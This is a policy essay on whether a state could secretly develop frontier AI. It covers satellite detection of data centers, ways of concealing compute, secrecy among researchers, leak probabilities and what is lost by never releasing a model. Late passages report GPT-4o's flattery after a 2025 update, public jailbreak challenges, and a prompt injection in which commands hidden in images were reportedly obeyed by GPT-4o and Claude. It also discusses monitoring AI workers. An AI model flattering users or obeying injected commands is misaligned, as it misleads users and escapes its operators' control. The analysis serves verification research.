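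Researchers could test how well a small stock of chips keeps up by giving a team a fixed cluster and everything other laboratories have published, then timing how long the team takes to match frontier models from known dates. If the team fell far behind the threefold rate, most progress would depend on scale or unpublished knowledge, and a few hundred thousand hidden chips would be much less of a threat. If the team kept pace with that rate, even a stock near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range could reach the present frontier within about six years.

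## Whether the data centers could be hidden

A state that has secretly gathered several hundred thousand chips still has to run them somewhere. In the earlier example of a three-month run of 10^27 operations, the 320,000 H100e continuously turn about 450 megawatts of electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. Outsiders are much more likely to notice this at one new site than if the state spreads the chips across ordinary-looking buildings or runs the job in a data center that is already publicly known.

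### What a data center looks like from above

Crews building a data center clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph sites frequently, and the images are free. Each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. To recognize the equipment, analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 50 centimeters or less.

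Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The second is rows of backup generators, and the third is a substation where the power lines arrive. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but its cables are still visible.

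The cooling equipment also gives away roughly how much computing a site can do. Analysts count the units, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they apply a simple formula:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

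Most estimates are less exact than that. In theory, the real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. When Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. The group expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to tune it. Misidentifying equipment causes much bigger errors. The group once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

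Analysts catch many errors in their reading of images by checking permits. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints. Analysts would have only the images for a hidden site.

Images can be more reliable than builders' statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but photographs from a specially arranged flight showed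 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. If the question is whether a rival has a secret site of 100,000 H100e, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 either way hardly matters compared with whether anyone would think to examine the building.

### Finding a site that nobody has announced

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction at known data centers but not to finding unknown ones, because even very large data centers may look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from a clue on the ground. After reading in The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, its analysts scanned Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized a building design that Amazon had used in Indiana. They would have had neither clue if they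 had been looking for a state institute that had never appeared in a newspaper and whose building had an unfamiliar design.

Epoch AI's coverage has nevertheless grown quickly since late 2025, when it had located about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the share had reached 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026. On December 3 the group estimated the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its database now has 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts.

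Much of what was missing in 2025 was therefore missing because nobody had mapped it yet. *How to Catch a GPU* still uses the 15 percent figure. About half of the world's AI computing power remains unlocated, partly because Epoch AI chooses to map the largest sites first, concentrate on the United States and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. The database is therefore a poor guide to how much a state could hide. A government would have far more resources for the search but might face deliberate concealment.

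One difference is that an intelligence agency with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images. The Federation of American Scientists reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, which no research group could pay repeatedly.

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of an acknowledged data center in China fairly well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and the company's disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

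In the United States, developers often buy land through companies whose names don't reveal the owner, and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites. These measures can keep neighbors from learning who is building, but the construction site remains visible and the owner's name usually becomes public. They are weak evidence that a state could hide a whole site from another state, because a foreign intelligence service can photograph the building without local help and is more interested in what the chips are doing than in who owns the land.

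### How small is too small to see

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how detection changes as a site shrinks. The table gives its findings for undisguised sites, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100e.

| Size of site (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Can outsiders pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
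| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

Ten thousand H100e fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. A data center with 1,000 H100e would not have towers, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable external cooling.

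Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data center. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Cryptocurrency mines could also be mistaken for data centers, and the United States alone has 137 known mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Investigators also need the utility to share its records, and a foreign utility working for the government behind the hidden program would not do so. A site with its own generators may not appear in the records at all.

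According to *How to Catch a GPU*, if a state actively conceals its data centers, current methods can no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 H100e, or even the site of 100,000 mentioned earlier. The paper names no such site, and it says that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain and that researchers have studied them too little.

The 10,000 figure for undisguised sites is not very firm either, because it rests on a single open study. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This shows that detection at 10 megawatts is possible, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Recognizing data centers in a sample is also easier than searching a country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million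 industrial buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

Amazon's standard data center, designed for ordinary commercial reasons, is already an exception to the rule. Epoch AI notes that it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, which is probably more than 10,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as companies pack chips more densely, but a state that put secrecy before efficiency might accept less dense equipment.

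Analysts look for cooling equipment, so the amount of computing a program could hide also depends on which chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, can draw 946 megawatts and provides 1.11 million H100e, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. At Horinger the figure is 2.1 kilowatts. Ten megawatts of equipment would thus provide almost 12,000 H100e with Colossus 2's chips but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's. Huawei chips may be the easiest for a Chinese program to acquire unnoticed, but at this rate they need about two and a half times as much power and cooling for the same amount of computing.

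### Factories, mines and the seabed

The simplest way to disguise a data center is to put it in an ordinary industrial building. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser consider this easier than building underground or at sea. The equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Scher and Thiergart write that satellites may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

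Infrared cameras might help find hidden data centers, because a building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, whereas a factory that closes at night cools down. Until recently, the images were too coarse for this. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, can show details as small as 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on working data centers. Even if the method works, it will also detect cold-storage warehouses and any factory that runs through the night.

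A state could also build underground, in a mine or an excavated cavern, and pass the digging off as mining or civil engineering. Technicians could reach the chips as easily as in any other building. But construction would be much slower, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, and the heat would still have to come out somewhere. Sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans through the ground, but according to *How to Catch a GPU* they have to be placed near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. They can also fail if the operator dampens the vibrations.

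A state might hide a data center on the seabed, where cold water would cool it. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts and held no GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. Teague and colleagues estimate that computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs would require 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing submarine cables can carry. It would also require 75 to 100 capsules of a size that nobody has verifiably operated underwater.

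Maintenance would be difficult in an underwater data center. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs are simple, such as unplugging and replugging a network connector or cleaning dust off a fiber, but in current underwater designs a technician can't make them without first raising the whole capsule. A state could install large numbers of spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays.

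An underwater data center would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would dilute its heat until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Its electrical equipment would hum, but a listener would probably need a microphone within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it, usually inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies.

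A seabed data center would be hardest to hide during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables such a site needs, and observers can track most of them by their transponders or by radar satellite. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Repairs would also repeatedly bring ships back to the same place. Teague and colleagues judge a seabed site possible but much less likely than an underground or disguised industrial one. Their argument seems strong for large training runs but is weaker for a small site that only runs finished models, because a fault there need not stop everything else.

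### Many small sites

Dividing the chips among many buildings makes each building less conspicuous. A run that needs 320,000 H100e would fill 32 sites of 10,000 or 320 sites of 1,000, and more if dividing the chips reduced efficiency. Concealment would then depend on how well these sites blend in with existing data centers.

*How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Thirty-two more would increase that number by 2 to 10 percent, and the number in any one country by considerably more. Data centers below 10 megawatts would be easier to hide among others, since the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges are probably too low by now, and factories provide further cover. Still, a country that suddenly gained dozens of data centers with no apparent customers would look strange, even if each building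 looked normal.

Splitting a training run across small sites also creates external network traffic that a rival might detect. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data. In one building, this traffic stays on the internal network, where nobody outside can observe it, but distant sites have to send it over links between them. Encryption hides the data, but a rival that taps the cables might still notice large, regular flows between buildings with no obvious reason to communicate. Companies have begun to link their own sites, and Epoch AI points out that one commercial reason is to use spare electricity in different places. As linked sites become more common, such traffic will look less suspicious.

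A program with many sites also gives a rival more chances to find one. The earlier calculation of those chances assumed that the sites were independent of one another, but they probably would not be. If they all used the same disguise, the rival might miss every site, or it might see through the disguise at one site and could then find the rest.

Small sites are a very awkward way to keep up with the frontier, more because of the scale required than the risk of detection. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. That would fill 250 sites of 10,000 each, nearly as many as the low estimate for data centers of that size worldwide in 2023.

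### Secret work at a known address

The state needs none of these disguises if it uses a data center that everybody knows about. Each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database could complete the 10^27 run on its own in three months. The smallest of the five, a Google site in Oklahoma with an estimated 637,000 H100e, would need only about half of its chips.

Satellites would show the building, cooling towers and substation, which an ordinary data center would also have, but not what the chips were being used for. Analysts can count the fans but can't see how fast they turn, so they can't tell how hard the chips are working. Average power use at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so they could do a good deal of extra work without their power use looking unusual. The public often doesn't know which company is using a data center, let alone for what.

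Inspectors allowed inside could learn more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant's design with the actual building. In a data center, this comparison would help confirm that there were no hidden rooms of undeclared chips, and security cameras could then show whether anyone moved the declared ones. Neither method would reveal a secret job running on a declared chip.

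Inspectors could also measure electricity, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on one older Nvidia chip and found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much hidden computing could have taken place. The limit becomes much tighter when inspectors combine the readings with other checks, such as rerunning the declared work themselves, but some of what this requires does not exist yet.

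Known data centers are the strongest argument against the view that AI is too big to hide. Their size makes them easy to find, but it also means that a large secret project can take up a modest share of one. Without a treaty there would be no inspectors or meters, so a rival that suspected secret work at a known site would have to break into the network or find somebody who worked there.

### How to test whether hiding works

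Experiments could test much of this dispute. A blind test like the one described earlier, in which analysts search satellite images for data centers known only to the testers, would have to count false alarms as well as misses, and it would have to be large. If analysts found all 30 sites in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 would take about 300 sites, a large share of the world's data centers above 10 megawatts.

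Two teams searching the same country separately could also estimate how many sites both had missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way:

total sites ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If two teams searched separately for data centers, and one found 40 and the other 50, with 20 on both lists, the country would have about 100, including 30 that neither team found. This estimate would be a minimum, because the method assumes that all sites are equally easy to find, and disguised sites are harder to find.

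With little effort, researchers could also use Epoch AI's records to measure how long a large data center goes unnoticed when nobody is hiding it. For every site in the database, old satellite images show when crews first cleared the land, and Epoch AI knows when it first noticed the site. If the gap between those dates were often longer than the roughly two years that construction takes, a state could hope to finish a training run at a hidden data center before anyone found it.

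Active concealment is the hardest part to test because somebody has to pay for a convincing disguise. A government could test it by asking its analysts to find a secret facility that another agency had built, such as a classified computing center. Intelligence agencies may already have done this, but they would have good reason not to publish the result. A public test could start by hiding a few megawatts of chips inside a working factory, then move to larger sites until the analysts began to find them.

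We lack evidence on whether a state could trade efficiency for secrecy by training a frontier-scale model across several dozen small sites. A company could provide it by training a model this way and publishing the extra cost and time. Whether a state could hide work in a known data center depends on how well inspectors can check what the chips are doing, so testing satellite images would not settle it. The way to find out is to have one team hide a job on a monitored cluster while another tries to detect it.

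## The researchers a hidden program would lose and the leaks it would risk

A state can hide training jobs from satellites by running them in a known data center, but the people who plan and run the jobs will still know about them. The state has to find these people in a small field, persuade them to give up public careers, and rely on them to keep quiet for years.

### What secrecy costs in talent

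The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, but its AI industry depends heavily on people from elsewhere. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the careers of leading AI researchers, found that about 38 percent of those at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, but a classified program would still lose a large part of the field.

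China depends less on foreigners, but many of its best researchers don't work for the state. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that much of China's AI elite emerged after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at big technology companies and private startups. A secret state institute would have to take staff from those firms, where colleagues would notice them leaving.

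An American top-secret clearance can take most of a year, and a candidate may accept another job while waiting. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency more than doubles during a nine-month wait. Pay is also a problem, since most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers make many times that. A contractor can set its own salaries, which is one reason a classified project inside a known company would be easier to staff than a government laboratory.

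A secret employer also can't advertise its success. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about companies that might hide rapid AI progress, argues that a successful public product makes hiring much easier, because people like the status of working somewhere important and well known and remember to look at its job openings. This is an impression, and the essay gives no hiring data.

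Still, some gifted people take jobs that bring no public credit. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, worked out a form of encryption that made three MIT academics famous when they independently invented it four years later. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. Cocks could do this largely alone, but people who train frontier models depend on know-how they pick up from one another. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher named Li, from the Singapore institute RSIS, on what happens when AI specialists move less freely between countries: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Staff in a hidden program could read everything published outside it, but they couldn't call a former colleague to ask why a method kept failing.

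A state can make up for this in several ways. It can offer chips. A program with 500,000 H100e and 500 researchers would have 1,000 H100e per researcher, far more than most university researchers could expect to get. It can also appeal to patriotism, which worked well for the Manhattan Project but is less reliable in peacetime. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The press had first learned of Google's role from people inside the company.

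The withheld-model arrangement avoids most of these problems. Researchers keep their jobs, salaries and colleagues, and foreigners can help train a model without knowing that the state will use it. But the researchers would lose the satisfaction of seeing the model released, and they might start to wonder why it wasn't.

### China's travel limits

The other way to keep researchers is to compel them to stay, and China's government has done more of this in 2026. It had long limited private travel by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that controls on private AI companies began at DeepSeek, and that by May other firms were also asking top engineers and researchers to hand in their passports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private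 Firms* (2026) reported the same month that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the government considered them strategically important.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the controls now cover the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, who need approval even for short trips. Beijing plans to add more people to the list over time. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of all restricted staff.

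A separate set of rules, Decree No. 841, took effect on September 15. It punishes violations, unlike the approval system, which restricts people who have done nothing wrong. According to the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), Article 4 lets the government stop citizens who violate export controls or technology transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) adds that citizens who harm national security while abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. A Taiwanese official complained that the decree legalizes border controls that previously had no legal basis.

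These travel limits would help a program stay hidden. Foreign intelligence officers often find it easier to meet a source outside the source's own country, and a researcher whose family must stay behind has a strong reason not to defect. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that offer is much less useful if the family can't leave.

The limits are weak evidence that China has such a program. They cover staff of well-known companies, and Bloomberg's sources say the aim is to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. Officials grew more worried after Meta bought the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered the companies to undo. A rival that obtained the full list of restricted people would learn whom Beijing considers important, and would have most reason to investigate the AI specialists with no known employer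 in the field.

Compulsion may also drive people away. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned in May that China's travel curbs could backfire, and Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might leave early in their careers. It is too soon to know whether either prediction is right.

### Whether silence still means anything

Flyorov could infer an American bomb program from missing papers because physicists in his field normally published. Many AI researchers no longer do. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training methods when it released the model in 2023, and other leading companies have also become more secretive. It is quite normal for a researcher to join one of them and publish nothing for three years.

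Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 researchers work near the frontier and 200 of them secretly join a state program and stop publishing. If only 2 percent of the others stop publishing for ordinary reasons, a rival that lists every silent researcher gets about 400 names, half of them from the program. If 40 percent of the others stop, the list has about 4,100 names, fewer than one in twenty from the program. This example shows why Flyorov could infer much more from the same silence than an analyst could today.

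Silence is still informative when it comes from people who usually publish. DeepSeek has described its methods in papers and released its weights, so an abrupt stop would deserve attention, although the company might only be protecting its business. Group departures are also easier to notice than individual ones. If eight experts on training models across distant sites left different employers in one year and none of them named a new one, it would probably not be a coincidence. A front organization's hiring could also expose it, for example if a weather institute recruited people whose main experience was in training chatbots.

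Scher suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most able to do such research, and check financial records for hiring and chip rentals. This could expose a new institute, but it works poorly against classified work inside a known company, because the researchers can keep the same employer and salary.

### Grimes's leak model

An insider can also simply tell someone. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how likely this is. The paper's purpose was to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies to any secret that many people share:

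L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that the secret gets out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that no one exposes it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this second figure as the average number of leaks per year and multiplies it by t to get the expected number over t years. The exponential converts that number into the probability of at least one leak.

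Grimes's preferred value of p is 4.09 in a million. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 2 percent chance of getting out within 5 years, while one shared by 30,000 people has an 82 percent chance of getting out within 15 years. The second case looks a lot like Biopreparat, where about 30,000 people worked on weapons and Pasechnik defected after 15 years, though many of them didn't know what they were working on.

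The value of p comes from PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance program that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that the agency's entire staff of 30,000 had known about it for six years, and that it had a 50 percent chance of being exposed in that time. The 82 percent is therefore only the PRISM case extended from six years to fifteen, which lowers the chance of staying secret from 0.5 to 0.5^2.5, or about 18 percent.

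Grimes also estimated p from two other scandals. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives almost the same p as PRISM. The other scandal was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Grimes assumed about 500 people had known about for six years. It gives a p of 245 in a million, 60 times higher than PRISM's. The table shows how much the choice of scandal affects the estimate.

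| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, p from PRISM | Chance of exposure, p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 6% | 96% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 82% | over 99.9% |

All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept tends to make p too high. Grimes concedes this but thinks the generous headcounts, which lower p, more than compensate. Far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM. If the true number was 3,000, p would be ten times higher, and a secret shared by 1,000 people would have an 18 percent chance of coming out within five years, instead of 2 percent. An estimate that uses the figure of 4 in a million should therefore count the whole payroll, including people who don't understand the program.

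Oddly, the formula also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know. With the lower p, the cap makes little difference at the sizes in the table. Without it, the 82 percent would be 84.

A more serious problem is that p depends on what the secret is. The people who exposed Grimes's three cases thought their employers were doing something wrong. A researcher who sees a hidden AI program as essential to national defense may be much less likely to talk, and one who thinks it could kill everybody may be much more likely. People also influence each other, so one resignation over safety could lead to several leaks, whereas the model treats each person's decision as independent.

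Former staff still know the secret, so turnover increases the number of people who could leak it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses a more general version of the formula that lets N change over time. If a program has 1,000 posts and replaces a fifth of its staff each year, about 1,800 people know the secret by the fifth year. People who resigned in anger may also be more likely to talk than current staff.

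Outsiders may not believe a whistleblower, although Grimes assumes that any leak is enough to expose the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical researcher who posts online that AI has begun to improve itself extremely fast. The public might ignore the post because it has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter on the essay replied that a whistleblower could bring proof, such as internal papers or logs of the model doing research by itself, and the essay's author became somewhat more optimistic that people would listen.

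Payments might encourage more people to come forward. Scher points to a US program for reporting financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But that program rewards people for helping their own government. An employee who exposed a state's secret AI program would probably need another country's protection, and the state would probably call the disclosure treason.

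### A secret can reach a rival without becoming public

Grimes's model is about insiders exposing a secret, and its examples are all public scandals. The Manhattan Project would count as a success on that measure until August 1945, even though Fuchs had already given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. A state that mainly fears a rival needs instead to estimate the chance that a foreign service will recruit one of its people or break into its network. Either event could go unreported, so the public record is a poor guide to how often they happen.

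AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment as intelligence sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their AI work. Mulligan thinks some would respond to the usual appeal to help the West beat China. Others, in Mulligan's view, would find that trivial compared with the danger AI poses to humanity, and would want to hear that only the United States can develop AI safely.

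AI also makes sources harder to meet. Mulligan expects security services to combine cameras, facial recognition and AI that searches the footage for suspicious behavior. Until now, watching a trained intelligence officer properly has taken several teams of people, and AI makes this much cheaper. A source can also use AI to invent secrets, with plausible documents and photographs, so a foreign service must be more careful about whom it believes. Even when a source is honest, an officer who doesn't know enough about AI may miss what is important.

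### When AI does the research

A hidden program would need fewer human researchers if AI could replace them. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans were still important to research at the leading companies. He expected AI to do a substantial share of that research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement took effect.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers. To explain why this would help with secrecy, it imagines a military project in North Korea whose researchers can't leave the site, are repeatedly interrogated and have all their conversations monitored. People work badly under such conditions, but the essay predicts that similar controls on AI workers would have few drawbacks. The project can record everything an AI reads and writes, erase its memory after each task, and use AI to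 monitor the remaining humans. The essay still considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, and it notes that controls on AI workers are effective only as far as someone can check that the AIs are really doing their tasks.

Automation would also make losing researchers less of a problem. A program that needs only 100 people can choose citizens it trusts, pay them extremely well and wait for their clearances. But it has to start small to get the full benefit. If a state replaces 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI halfway through, all 1,000 will still know the secret, including the 900 who lost their jobs.

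Mulligan argues that AI will make individual human sources more valuable, because satellites and interception will be cheap enough for everyone to use but still won't reveal some information, such as what is on a computer with no outside connection or what a country's leaders intend. Mulligan accepts that spying through human sources loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets. A rival spying on a hidden program has fewer people to approach, but each of them probably knows far more than a compartmentalized worker did. It can also concentrate on them once it knows who they are.

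The AI workers create another risk, because their instructions, experiments and results all exist as files. An intruder who copied those files could learn more than dozens of human spies could report. With p from PRISM, cutting the staff from 1,000 to 100 lowers the five-year chance of a leak from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If the greater use of AI raised the yearly chance of a successful intrusion by just 0.4 percentage points, it would cancel that gain. With p from the FBI case, the increase would have to be nearly 18 points. Whether automation makes a program safer depends largely on how likely its people were to leak. It probably helps most on an isolated network, where hackers would struggle to get in without an insider.

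### How to find out how many people must know

Researchers could estimate p much better from programs that governments have declassified on schedule. They would take every program that a government declassified over some period, whether or not it had leaked earlier, and count the people with access, the years of secrecy and the leaks. This sample would include successes such as GCHQ's encryption work, which Grimes's method leaves out. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 4 in a million, researchers would need about 730,000 person-years without a leak, or 73 programs of 1,000 people that each lasted ten years. They should count foreign penetrations separately, using the archives of the services that ran the spies.

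The number of people a program needs is easier to study. A leading AI company could give a team of 50 people the same chips and AI systems as its main research group, forbid them to consult anyone else, and measure how far they fell behind after a year. If they kept up, a state could run a hidden program with 50 people, and Grimes's formula would give it about an 89 percent chance of staying secret for ten years, even with the higher p. If they fell far behind, the state would have to accept slower progress or add many more people who could leak the secret.

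China's travel limits provide a natural test of whether compulsion drives researchers away. A study could compare Chinese AI graduates from before and after 2026 to see whether more of the later group leave the country before their work becomes important enough to restrict. It would need to separate the effect of the limits from that of changes in American visa policy, which also influence where graduates go.

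Analysts could test career signals on the publication records of several thousand scientists from past decades, including some now known to have moved into classified work. If the analysts could pick out those people without also flagging hundreds who had simply joined companies, it would still be worth monitoring which scientists stop publishing.

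## Feedback, revenue and deterrence lost by never releasing a model

A secret program would have no customers, even if it found good researchers and kept them quiet. A company that releases a model earns money, sees new kinds of tasks, complaints and attacks, and collects data for its next model. How much a state would lose by going without these depends on what it wants the model for. A system that breaks one kind of encryption needs only a few users, but a general assistant for an army's staff has to handle thousands of people asking for things its builders never thought of.

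### What users give a developer

In 2022 OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly from prompts that customers had typed into its earlier models. It paid about 40 labelers to write good answers and rank the models' attempts, then trained on the results. The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also learned from the prompts what customers wanted. About 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent for classification or question answering, which public training sets of the time concentrated on. The labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on those public sets.

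A state can hire labelers too, but in 2022 it would have had to guess what to ask them. Researchers have since published large collections of real conversations with chatbots, so it would have to guess less now. Those collections show what civilians ask, but they are little help in predicting what a submarine crew or a code-breaker would need.

Large numbers of users also run into rare failures. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs roughly

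number of uses = 3 ÷ failure rate

so a failure that happens once in a million uses takes about three million uses to find. Sacra, an investor-research site, counts about 40 million smaller customers of Anthropic. If each used the model once a day, one of them would probably hit the failure within two hours. A hidden program whose 500 staff each gave the model 50 tasks a day would need four months. AI agents could get through three million tasks much faster, but they would mostly repeat the kinds of task that somebody in the program had already thought of.

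Even careful testing can miss faults that users quickly notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Within days people were posting examples of the model's absurd flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the problem. A program without customers would at least have no incentive to train its model to please them.

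Outsiders also expose a model's weaknesses by attacking it. In 2024 Anthropic invited people to break a safeguard meant to stop a model from answering ten dangerous questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single method that worked for all ten. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week, with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got the model to answer all eight, one of them using a single method for every question. The later version refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to break, but the result still suggests that an invited group can miss weaknesses that the public will find.

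A hidden program can reduce the risk from its users by vetting them, but enemies can still attack its model through the material it reads. According to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, researchers at a military-linked university in Nanjing hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude reportedly obeyed them. OpenAI and Anthropic can read about such an attack and work on a defense. Outside researchers can't test a hidden model for the same weakness, so the first outsider to try the attack on it might be an enemy in a war.

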